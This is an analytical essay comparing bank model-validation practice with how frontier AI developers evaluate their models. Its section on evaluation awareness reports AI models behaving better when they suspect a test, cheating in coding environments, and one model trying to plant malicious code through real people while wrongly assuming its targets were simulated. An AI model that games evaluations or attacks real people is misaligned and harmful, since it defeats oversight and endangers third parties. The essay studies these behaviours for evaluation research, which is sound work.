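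The chance of a harmful action grows with repetition, as does an attacker's chance of getting past a filter. If an agent has a probability *h* of taking a harmful action at each step, its chance of taking at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With *h* at 1 in 100,000 and a task of 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 percent. To show that the chance over such a task is lower than that, a developer has to show that *h* is below 1 in 100,000.

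A tester can show that a failure rate is low by running many tests and finding no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Supporting a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials if none fail, or about 474,000 in total if one does.

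Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes a lot of testing and provides fairly weak assurance. At that rate, an agent that makes 5,000 payments a day will make a bad payment about every 20 days, which a bank could probably tolerate. A service that handles 10 million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. If a failure could kill thousands of people, the acceptable rate is far lower, and the number of trials needed to verify it soon becomes impractical.

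Someone also has to judge each trial. At five minutes each, reading 300,000 outputs would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use automated graders, which make mistakes too. If a grader misses half of all failures, 300,000 trials with no failure reported support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 50,000, rather than 1 in 100,000.

The formula requires independent trials that represent real use. Running one prompt 300,000 times would reveal little about other prompts. Attackers make representative testing harder because they search for cases the testers left out. Nagaraj and Lee contrast attackers with economic conditions, which drive loan losses but do not adapt to a bank's controls.

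Reverse stress testing, a method borrowed from banking, does not require a representative sample. The tester starts from a disaster, such as an agent emptying a bank's accounts, and works backward to the permissions, instructions and mistakes that would have to coincide to cause it. This can expose a route that a developer should close, but it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to take it.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

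A lending formula gives the same answer in a validator's office as in a branch, but an AI model may answer differently if something in the prompt or setting suggests that it is being tested. Nagaraj and Lee say this problem has "no banking analogue". It undermines the calculation above, because trials in which a model recognizes the test may not represent its behavior elsewhere.

Models now commonly recognize tests. In tests that AISI reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. Considering the possibility does not necessarily change what a model does, so Anthropic used a narrower measure in the system card it published with the model in November. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,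 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

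Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 percent of them, only 12,000 of 300,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the bound weakens from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. If it suspects 43 percent, the bound is about 1 in 57,000. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the actual effect of suspicion on behavior is unknown. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction.

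A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming environment with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and in 7 percent with it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the result probably bears on Mythos 5.2 as well.

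The experiment took a couple of days and tested the extra line in only one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But another observation in the same post supports them. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. A validator who had used only the purpose-built environments would have concluded that the developer had nearly solved the problem.

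Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a simulation. During an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code through real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

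Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may disappear if it came from awareness of the test.

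The best response would be to run the same scenarios with stronger and weaker signs that they are tests, as peralice did on a small scale, and to publish the difference in the model's behavior. Validators could use this as something like a correction factor, but it would cover only the signs that testers thought to vary, and a model may pick up on others.

### What bank validators do instead

Bank validators make generative AI testable by first defining the task it will perform. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarize customer complaint calls. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would have people score a sample of the summaries for completeness, factual accuracy and fluency. Software first sorts the transcripts into clusters by meaning, to make sure the sample covers every kind of call. Scoring each cluster separately can show, for example, that the model summarizes card disputes well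 but mortgage complaints badly.

The validators also make small changes that should not matter, such as swapping in synonyms or adding misspellings, and check that the summary keeps its meaning. For a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, they might shuffle the order of the passages. To find invented facts at scale, they can use software that checks whether a statement contradicts its source. They can also generate several answers to the same question and look for disagreement, although this will miss an error that the model makes every time. Because automated scores can be wrong, the paper recommends that people check a sample of the scores and estimate the error.

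Validators also compare the model with a simpler alternative. If a program that copies out the most important sentences from a call does almost as well, the bank may not need a generative model. This is one of the more useful habits to borrow from banks, though it suits a company choosing a tool better than a developer whose business is building the most capable model.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino focus on how a language model's answers to the same question can vary. They run one prompt many times, starting afresh each time, and group answers that mean the same thing. Suppose a model classifies a borrower 100 times and answers "approve" 90 times, "refer to an officer" 8 times and "decline" twice. The tester then adds the borrower's age to the prompt, and the counts become 80, 12 and 8. Half the sum of the absolute changes, called the total variation distance, is 10 percentage points. It measures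 how much adding the age changed the answers, but a person still has to decide whether age should affect them.

They acknowledge that rare answers may never appear in the sample, and that a bank using a closed model through its supplier's interface cannot verify that the runs are independent. The findings apply only to the model, prompt and settings tested, so an update by the supplier can make them obsolete. They also consider exhaustive validation infeasible, because users can phrase a task in countless ways, and recommend controls and continued testing while the system is in use.

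The Wells Fargo paper also relies on controls. A bank can restrict a tool to its approved task, train and limit its users, filter its inputs and outputs, and have an expert review each output before anyone acts on it. These measures make up for much of what the tests cannot show, but they make the tool less useful, since reviewing every output reduces the work it saves. A general-purpose model loses even more of its usefulness, because customers are paying for its ability to do many things without such restrictions.

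The validation report should disclose gaps in the testing. In the FDIC text, the report covers which aspects of the model the validators reviewed, possible deficiencies under a range of economic conditions, and whether the model needs adjustments or other controls to compensate. A summary for managers states the model's purpose, the results, the main limitations and the key assumptions. For the call summarizer, a good report would give the number of summaries that people read and the error rate for each type of call, and would state that nobody could check the training data.

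Frontier developers publish some of the same material. The limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A bank validator who reported such a limitation would also have to determine what adjustment or control it required.

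## Who validates: independence and skill

A validator has to know a model well enough to find its weaknesses and be willing to report them to managers. In 2011 the bank agencies therefore asked that validators be both skilled and independent of the model's builders. Skill and independence are hard to combine, because the people who know a model best are usually its builders.

### What the agencies asked for in 2011

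The agencies asked for some independence rather than complete separation. In the FDIC text, validation involves "a degree of independence from model development and use". As a general rule, validators were to have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result. The purpose of independence was to give them a reason to look for faults.

Suppose the head of lending earns a bonus of $30 per loan. Correcting the lending model's default estimate from 2 to 4 percent would raise interest rates and cut the number of loans from 10,000 to 7,000, which would cost the head of lending $90,000. A validator who reports to that person has a reason to accept the lower estimate. Moving the validator to the risk department helps only if the validator's bonus doesn't depend on how much the bank lends.

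For this reason the agencies also suggested tying validators' pay and performance reviews directly to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they were. This is hard to do well, because paying for each fault found encourages validators to report trivial ones, and paying for finishing on time encourages them to pass models too easily. The agencies did not propose a formula, but they said corporate culture helps if it encourages people to question decisions.

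Separate reporting lines could support independence, but examiners and banks were to judge it "by actions and outcomes". The evidence included how clear the documents were, what problems objective people had raised, and how managers had responded. By this standard, a validation team with its own floor and its own executive would look weak if it had approved every model for five years without a serious objection.

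Developers and users could do some of the validation themselves where they were best placed to. An independent party then had to review their work critically and do additional work. Validators also needed enough technical skill to follow a complex model and a good knowledge of the business that used it. They could learn from the developer, but could not treat the developer as an objective source or their only one.

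### The 2026 wording

In their April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies put the rigor of a review above organizational structure, but they still ask for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". They also mention conflicts of interest, such as misaligned incentives between development and validation groups. But as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out, they dropped the detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers.

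The change is small in principle, since banks were already expected to judge independence by results under the 2011 text. In practice, it shifts the burden of explanation from the bank to the examiner. A bank whose validators reported to the head of lending previously had to show why this did no harm. Under the new text, an examiner who dislikes the arrangement has to show that the reviews themselves were poor, and cannot criticize the bank merely for departing from the guidance.

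The main argument for the new wording is that the old wording made skilled people spend too much time on formalities. The OCC presented the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and fit supervision to a bank's size and risk. According to KPMG's *From compliance to value* (2026), the rigidity of the old guidance often led validators to work on models that posed no material risk and to run tests designed to tick boxes. KPMG sells help with the transition, but banks make a similar complaint in Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*. The new wording also makes it easier to use outside validators. A practitioner quoted in ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* considers such arrangements defensible if the outsiders have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners.

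A small bank has the strongest case for this flexibility. If it employs three people who understand credit models, moving one to a separate department leaves two to build the models and one to check them without a colleague to consult on difficult points. The bank may get better reviews by letting the three check one another's work.

The argument for the old wording is that an examiner can easily verify structure by checking an organization chart to see whom the validators work for. Judging whether a review was rigorous requires much of the validator's own skill, and the examiner may not discover a weak review until the model has failed. A bank under pressure to cut costs can also merge its validators with its developers and say, perhaps sincerely, that the reviews are as rigorous as ever.

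Bank model risk executives seem to value the old guidance, SR 11-7, more than their employers' lobbyists do. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association for large banks, called for its repeal. *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* reports that senior model risk executives disagreed because they wanted consistent supervision and audit. They also had an interest in keeping the guidance, since it supported their budgets and standing. But they have to tell business units when their models are wrong, and that is easier with a written expectation from the supervisor.

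The 2011 wording seems the better one to copy for large organizations. It set a default structure and allowed exceptions, while the 2026 text keeps only the exceptions. The complaint about wasted effort is about how many models validators had to review and how often, and the agencies could have reduced both without changing the guidance on independence.

### Distance and knowledge

The developer of the lending model knows things that she didn't document. She may have tried including the applicant's employer and dropped it because the records were messy, or patched a gap in the 2019 data. An independent validator has to reconstruct such choices from the documents and interviews, and won't ask about a patch that nobody mentioned.

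If the developer runs the tests and the validator only reads the results, the developer can choose which tests to report. Suppose a flawed model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the best result, the report has a 67 percent chance of showing a pass. If the validator chooses one test in advance, the chance stays at 20 percent. Even an honest developer can report selectively, because it is natural to assume that a failed test was badly set up. This is a good reason for the 2011 requirement that the independent party do additional work beyond reading the results.

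A validator can also build a second model from the same data. This forces the validator to face the same choices as the developer and notice where a different choice would have changed the answer. The work is slow, and may take a few weeks for a model of 10,000 household loans. A validator can't do this for a frontier AI model, which takes a large team and an enormous amount of computing power to train.

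Validators who are kept at a distance from the business also tend to know less about it. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa and found that only 40 percent of respondents had dedicated model risk staff with the expertise to validate models that detect financial crime, such as fraud or money laundering. The others presumably rely on generalists, who can check the statistics but may not know how a money launderer would split up a payment.

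### Size, skills and workload of validation teams

By 2026 most banks had placed validation in an independent control group, a structure the agencies then stopped emphasizing. RMA (2024), an association of bank risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, and found that 85 percent of institutions housed validation within an independent control group, up from 64 percent in 2022. Over the same period, the share that split model risk work between the business and a separate function fell from 21 to 3 percent. ProSight (2026), in a survey conducted just before the new guidance came out, put the share reporting into an independent control group at 89 percent. But only 54 percent of its respondents thought their institution did very or extremely well at understanding why independence matters.

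Model developers outnumber validators at banks. *Highlights and Analysis from RMA's Second Model Risk Management Survey*, in The RMA Journal, reports a median of two developers per validator among 53 institutions. In Deloitte's survey, 54 percent of large banks (those with more than €100 billion in assets) had over 100 people developing models, but only 16 percent had over 100 validating them. Checking a model usually takes less work than building one, so the imbalance is less alarming than it looks.

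The largest US banks have big validation teams but want more staff. Respondents at banks with more than $250 billion in assets told RMA that they had 115 internal validators on average and were 18 short of their ideal, a gap of about 14 percent. By 2026, respondents at banks of every size were telling ProSight that they lacked staff. Cost kept 69 percent from expanding validation, and 55 percent named talent as an obstacle. These shortfalls are probably somewhat inflated, because heads of model risk answer many of the surveys and department heads rarely report having too many people.

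Smaller banks have very few validators. Medium-sized banks in Deloitte's survey had 132 models on average, and two thirds of those banks had fewer than ten validators. If a full validation takes one person eight weeks, validating 132 models takes 1,056 weeks of work. Ten people who each work 44 weeks a year would need about 2.4 years to finish, with no time for new models. Unsurprisingly, respondents told Deloitte they validate only 39 percent of their models every year. They validate another 35 percent every two or three years, and the rest every five years, once, or never.

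Some banks hire outsiders to fill the gap. PwC's *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2025) surveyed 65 financial institutions, many of them in South America, and 43 percent used some outside help with model risk. Of those, 71 percent said they had too much work for their own staff, 43 percent said they lacked skilled people, and only 14 percent said they wanted to preserve independence. Banks that hire outsiders still need skilled staff, because under the 2011 guidance someone inside the bank had to be able to understand and evaluate the outsiders' work.

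Validators' workload is growing. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* found that the number of validations at banks in its survey of Europe, the Middle East and Africa had risen by more than 10 percent in a year, and that about 80 percent of banks expected more models to need validation the following year. Risk.net's 44-bank study, *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), reports that teams are taking on more AI work with flat resources.

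McKinsey estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30 to 50 percent. But only 26 percent of the banks in Deloitte's survey said that the automation they had installed so far had significantly improved efficiency, while 36 percent had seen no effect on efficiency and 48 percent had seen no effect on accuracy. Much of this automation runs standard statistical tests, which were probably never the slowest part of validation.

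Validation skills are scarcest in AI. Three quarters of the banks in Deloitte's survey assigned less than 5 percent of their validation staff to AI models, which at a bank with 40 validators means fewer than two people. A quarter of the banks that McKinsey surveyed had a dedicated team for validating generative and agentic AI, but only 4 percent had built dedicated tools for it. American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* reported that technology companies were drawing qualified candidates away from banks, which increasingly had to outsource validation.

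These surveys rely on bankers' accounts of their own departments, so supervisors' findings are a useful check. The most systematic findings come from the euro area, where the rules on models used to calculate capital are binding. The European Central Bank's (ECB's) *Interim update on the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM)* (2019) covers a review that planned about 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks. By the time of the update, the ECB had issued formal decisions on general topics, such as governance and validation, to 21 banks. Four of them had not strictly separated validators from staff who did tasks such as model development, and three gave their validators too few resources for a robust process.

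Those 21 banks had each broken at least one rule, so the shares would be lower among all the banks reviewed. But Management Solutions (2021) reports that, in the final results, the organization and activities of the validation function were among the three subjects that accounted for most of the findings on general topics.

### Banks that gain from low estimates

An organization chart does not show whether a bank's estimates are unbiased. Economists have tested this by looking at models that banks have a reason to bias. Large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they need, so a lower estimate saves them money. A bank with $10 billion of equity and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10 percent. If lower estimates reduce risk-weighted assets to $80 billion, the ratio rises to 12.5 percent, although the bank has raised no money and its borrowers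 are no safer.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined quarterly value-at-risk data from fewer than two dozen large banks in North America and Europe over roughly the decade to 2012. At a 99 percent confidence level, a bank's losses should exceed its value-at-risk on about 0.6 days per quarter, however much capital it has. Banks' losses exceeded it substantially more often in the quarter after their equity had fallen. The effect was strongest when the financial system was under stress and at banks with larger trading operations.

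This pattern could arise without deliberate underreporting, because markets become more volatile in a crisis, which both reduces a bank's equity and produces losses that a model based on calmer years would not predict. The study therefore also used the steps in the Basel penalty for exceedances, where the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. Banks' behavior differed around the threshold as one would expect if they were trying to save capital, and honest forecasting errors would not easily explain that difference.

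*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) makes a cleaner comparison by using syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company under one contract and each estimates the chance that the company will default. Because the borrower is the same, differences between the estimates must come from the banks. In US supervisory data from the early 2010s, banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so weak banks hiring weak modelers cannot fully explain it. Across a loan portfolio, the difference in estimated default probability reached one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9 to 12 percent.

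Evidence from Germany suggests that some banks knew their models understated risk. When Germany introduced capital rules based on banks' own models in 2007, banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could therefore compare loans under the old and new rules at the same time within the same bank. Banks systematically underreported risk under the new rules, and did so more when they had more to gain. An early version of the paper estimated that the reported default probabilities were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. It also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which is hard to explain unless the loan officers knew the risk was greater.

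For the 10,000 household loans, a shortfall of that size would mean 50 to 100 unexpected defaults and a further loss of $500,000 to $1 million. A validator could easily overlook it in a single year, since a sound model can miss by almost 30 defaults by chance alone. A small bias always in the profitable direction is easier to detect across many banks than within one.

None of the three studies isolates the validation unit, so we can't tell whether validators missed the bias, reported it and were overruled, or never saw the model. The German data come from outside the United States and, like the trading data, begin before the 2011 guidance. The syndicated loan study is the most relevant because it draws much of its data from US banks after 2011, but those were the first years of the guidance, when many banks were still building their validation teams. These papers don't show that independent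 validation fails, but they make it hard to believe that having a validation process is enough when the whole bank profits from a low risk estimate.

### Evaluators inside frontier developers

A frontier developer also gains from a low estimate of risk. If its tests show that a new model has no dangerous abilities, it can release the model sooner and with cheaper safeguards. The people who run those tests are mostly its own employees, and company documents include only some of what a bank examiner would ask about these testers.

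Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests models for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In 2025 Fortune reported that the team sat in the company's policy arm, which put some distance between it and the people who train the models. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, test results went into a capability report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic had just given the latter job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan had the skill and standing for the job, but as a co-founder with responsibility for research, he also had a stake in the outcome.

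Anthropic has also tried something close to the bank arrangement. In October 2025 it published a pilot report, written by its alignment researchers, on the risk of sabotage by its models. The Alignment Stress-Testing team, a separate group but still within Anthropic, reviewed the report critically, and the company published that review along with one from outside. The 2011 guidance allowed this kind of division, in which people close to the model do the validation work and someone else critically reviews it.

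OpenAI assigns the testing to its Preparedness team. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, the results go to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes recommendations to company leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI then publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. The card appears under OpenAI's name, so outsiders generally can't tell whether the evaluators wrote the conclusions or someone softened them.

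Google DeepMind comes closest to the wording of the bank guidance. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes "assurance evaluations" that staff outside the model development team run to inform release decisions. The developers receive the main findings but not the test prompts, which stops them from training the model to pass. It is less clear how far this separation applies to tests for the most dangerous capabilities. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads one of the two internal councils of senior staff that review safety questions.

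Equity is the largest difference from banks. All three companies pay many employees partly in shares, and none of the frameworks described here makes an exception for evaluators. Many bank employees own shares too, but one lending model among several hundred will hardly move a large bank's share price. A frontier developer may have only one flagship model at a time, so delaying it could noticeably lower the company's value. If an evaluator holds $2 million in shares and a delay cuts that value by 5 percent, the evaluator loses $100,000.

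Equity can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped these terms after Vox reported on them, and said it had never taken anyone's equity on this basis. Anthropic's October 2024 policy ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. That removes one penalty for candor, whereas the bank agencies had suggested paying evaluators for critical work.

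The frameworks also leave out the number of evaluators, the ratio of evaluators to developers, who sets evaluators' bonuses, and how often their findings have changed a model or its safeguards. A developer could publish most of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor. The last figure would be the most informative, because it would best help readers judge independence by actions and outcomes.

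Technical skill is a smaller problem for frontier AI companies than for banks, since the AI companies employ many of the people best able to test their models. This sharpens the trade-off between independence and knowledge. To find out what a model can do, a tester may have to retrain it, connect it to tools and try many ways of prompting it, and the training team is usually best at this. A less experienced tester may get a reassuring result only because the testing was poor. The equivalent of a bank validator's business knowledge is harder to find, because it means knowing how people make pathogens or break into power grids, and much of that expertise is in governments.

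The 2011 division of labor suits this situation well. The training team could help bring out the model's abilities, while evaluators who have a separate reporting line and whose pay doesn't depend on the release could choose the tests in advance, repeat some of them, and write the conclusions. Developers could also borrow the design of the syndicated loan study by having evaluation teams from several companies test the same set of models, including their own, and checking whether each team rates its employer's models as safer than the other teams do. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step in this direction in the summer of 2025, when each ran some of its safety tests on the other's public models. One exchange is too little to measure bias, but regular exchanges could show whether ratings become more lenient when a company is under pressure to release.

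## The power to change or block a model

Independent, skilled reviewers achieve little without influence, the third condition of effective challenge. In January 2012, nine months after the agencies issued the 2011 guidance, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase found faults in a risk model but approved it anyway. The bank later lost more than $6 billion on the positions whose risk the model was supposed to measure.

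### What influence consists of

The FDIC text attributes validators' influence to explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers. Validators need the authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. The person they report to needs enough rank to get problems fixed on time. Suppose the validator of the lending model reports the income error, and the head of lending says the repair can wait until next year. A validator with the right to escalate can take it to the chief risk officer, and then to a committee of the board.

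Escalation leaves the decision to someone else, but the 2011 guidance also gave control staff some power of their own, including the authority to restrict a model's use. If a model's faults were too severe to repair, the bank was to reject it. Control staff could grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation, but the agencies wanted timelines for finishing the work and limits on the model's use in the meantime. A deadline is important because a bank already using a model has little reason to finish checking it, and an exception that renews automatically amounts to an approval. The 500-loan limit on the lending model, for example, might run until 30 June, after which branches return to the old model unless the validators have approved the new one.

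The FDIC text suggests testing validators' influence by looking for a pattern of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. Such a pattern is better evidence than a job title, but it is easy to misread. Validators who change nothing in 40 reviews may be powerless, or they may work with excellent developers. A long list of changes may consist of trivial corrections. Validators also often approve a model on condition that its developers fix something later, and a record that counts these conditions as changes will overstate the validators' influence. Counting the conditions that developers met on time, and checking what happened to the models whose developers did not, would be more informative.

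### Why the traders wanted a new model

The fullest account of the JPMorgan case is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which draws on nearly 90,000 documents and a report by the bank's task force. The losses arose in the Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits the bank had not lent out. Most of this money was in safe bonds, but a team in London also traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies defaulting. One trader became known as "the London Whale" because the team's positions were so large. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D* (Metrick, 2019), the task force concluded that senior managers scrutinized this office less than the businesses that served clients, even though its assets were almost double the bank's equity.

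In late 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, because new international rules were about to raise the capital the bank had to hold against them. The obvious way to do this was to shrink the portfolio, but four banks held about 90 percent of the market, so closing positions would have moved prices against JPMorgan. *A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017) reports an internal estimate that closing 35 percent of the portfolio could cost $516 million.

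On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio, sent the head of the office a cheaper plan from the traders. It would cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion through changes to models. A new value-at-risk model accounted for only $500 million of the total, but value-at-risk also limited how much the traders could hold. The value-at-risk limit was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank.

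Martin-Artajo gave the work to Patrick Hagan, a senior quantitative analyst who worked with the traders and had never designed a value-at-risk model. JPMorgan called this somewhat unusual but within its policy. Hagan spent about two months adapting another model he had been developing, and told the subcommittee that he had felt rushed. His incentives were poor because he reported to the people whose limit the model would loosen. The 2011 guidance allowed this arrangement because it called for validators, not developers, to be independent, but the arrangement made the review more important.

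The traders had a case against the old model. At its 95 percent confidence level, losses should have exceeded the model's estimate on 12 or 13 days a year, and Hagan said they had not done so at all in the previous year. If the model had been accurate and each day independent, the chance of 250 days without such a loss would have been about 1 in 370,000. A validator could reasonably have concluded that the old model overstated risk. But during 2011 the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion in net notional value, which is the amount insured after offsetting protection bought against protection sold. The record therefore came largely from smaller positions and was weak evidence about the larger ones.

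### How the reviewers came to approve it

The bank's Model Review Group belonged to its risk division, so it was formally independent of the traders. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and examined any differences.

On 16 January 2012 new trades pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits, where they stayed for four days. After such a breach, the unit had to start reducing its exposure immediately unless everyone responsible for the limit approved an exception, according to a bank slide in the Senate subcommittee's exhibits. On 23 January Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved an exception that raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. According to the request they approved, a new model was awaiting approval and would cut the office's value-at-risk by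 44 percent.

This temporary exception came with no plan for the traders to sell if the new model wasn't ready, though it otherwise looks like a good one because it was small, brief and approved by top executives. Without such a plan, the deadline put more pressure on the reviewers than on the traders. On the day Dimon and Hogan approved the increase, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force later found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried as a result and might have been more willing to overlook flaws.

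The reviewers were competent enough to notice that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with someone copying data by hand from one to the next, and they called this process error-prone. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) explains that they also wanted the office to fix how the model priced contracts that seldom traded. The model carried the same price over from day to day, which made these contracts look more stable than they were.

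The reviewers also skipped more basic checks. They did little back-testing, because the office lacked the data, and they did not compare the new model's results with the old one's. The Senate subcommittee found no sign that they asked why the same portfolio now appeared so much less risky. Hagan himself had written that his method would generally produce higher figures. Anyone who had read that and then seen the forecast of a 44 percent fall should have stopped the process. This was a failure of competence, or at least of diligence, and comparing the two models' results could have prevented it.

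The group approved the model on 30 January. It had asked for plans to fix the problems, with completion dates, but nobody set the dates, the office never carried out the plans and the reviewers did not follow up. Influence failed at this step. The traders could ignore the reviewers' conditions and keep using the model, so the conditions fell short of the tight constraints that the 2011 guidance expected. The group could instead have set the approval to expire on 1 March unless the office had automated the calculation by then.

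The reviewers would have needed support from senior risk managers to enforce such a condition, and they probably lacked it. According to task force findings reported by CFO magazine, some risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices. The office's new chief risk officer, who should have backed the reviewers, had told Hogan that the new model was the most important remedy for the breach and was therefore waiting for them to approve it.

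### From approval to a $6 billion loss

The new model halved the office's value-at-risk for 27 January, from $132 million to $66 million. Managers had discussed cutting the limit from $95 million to $70 million at the same time, but kept it at $95 million. Measured by the old model, that limit now allowed about $190 million of risk, and a $70 million limit would have allowed about $140 million. To hold the traders to the same risk as before, the bank would have needed a limit of about $47.5 million. Ina Drew, who ran the office, later told the subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once". Managers were responsible for setting the limit, so this failure was theirs rather than the reviewers'.

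Part of the fall came from a mistake in a spreadsheet. To measure how much a rate had moved, the model was supposed to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average. The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead, which made every movement appear half as large as it was. A rise from 4.0 to 4.2 percent, for example, came out as a relative movement of about 2.4 percent instead of 4.9 percent. The task force thought this had probably halved the estimated volatility. It is unclear how much of the total fall this explains, because the new model also differed from the old one by design. A reviewer could have found the error by recalculating one line by hand. The model also contained a component that the reviewers had never tested or approved.

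The traders used the extra room under their risk limit to expand the portfolio, whose net notional value reached $157 billion by the end of March, triple its size at the start of the year. On 6 April the office's value-at-risk was $68 million under the new model, but would have been $192 million under the old one. The OCC told the subcommittee that the traders would have had to reduce their risk if the bank had not hurried the new model's approval. That is likely but not certain, because the managers had already raised the limit once and could have raised it again.

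Drew stopped the trading on 23 March, but the bank needed the rest of the year to close the positions while other investors traded against it. Losses reached $6.2 billion by December. JPMorgan returned to its old model in May, and Dimon told Congress in June that the new model had let the traders take more risk and had "contributed to what happened".

Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, put the penalties at $1.02 billion. JPMorgan paid $300 million to the OCC, $200 million each to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, about $220 million to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and $100 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The settlements also covered other misconduct, including how traders valued their positions, so no one can say how much of the total resulted from the model's approval.

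### Failures that validation prevented

The JPMorgan case shows how validation can fail at a bank with an independent review group, but not how often it does. A rejected model causes no loss, and banks keep their validation reports private, so if a bank's validators stop 19 of 20 dangerous models, the public will hear only about the twentieth.

The bank had a partial success in the same quarter. The traders wanted to change a second measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress. The estimate rose from just under $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion in late February. The office's chief market risk officer said the results looked like "garbage". C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model group, replied that the model had not changed, and that a $33 billion increase in the traders' positions fully explained the latest $3 billion rise.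 Hagan first criticized the model's mathematics, then proposed dividing positions between two capital calculations in whatever way produced the lowest total. Venkatakrishnan's group defended its model, and he eventually persuaded Drew that it was accurate.

The estimate was very close to the final loss, partly by luck, since the measure was never meant as a forecast. The episode suggests that model experts at JPMorgan could resist traders. But they were defending a model that the bank already used, which is easier than delaying one that colleagues are impatient to use. And although the experts won the argument, the bank did not reduce the portfolio in time. According to the subcommittee, the traders made disastrously large trades in the second half of March, after they had received the warning.

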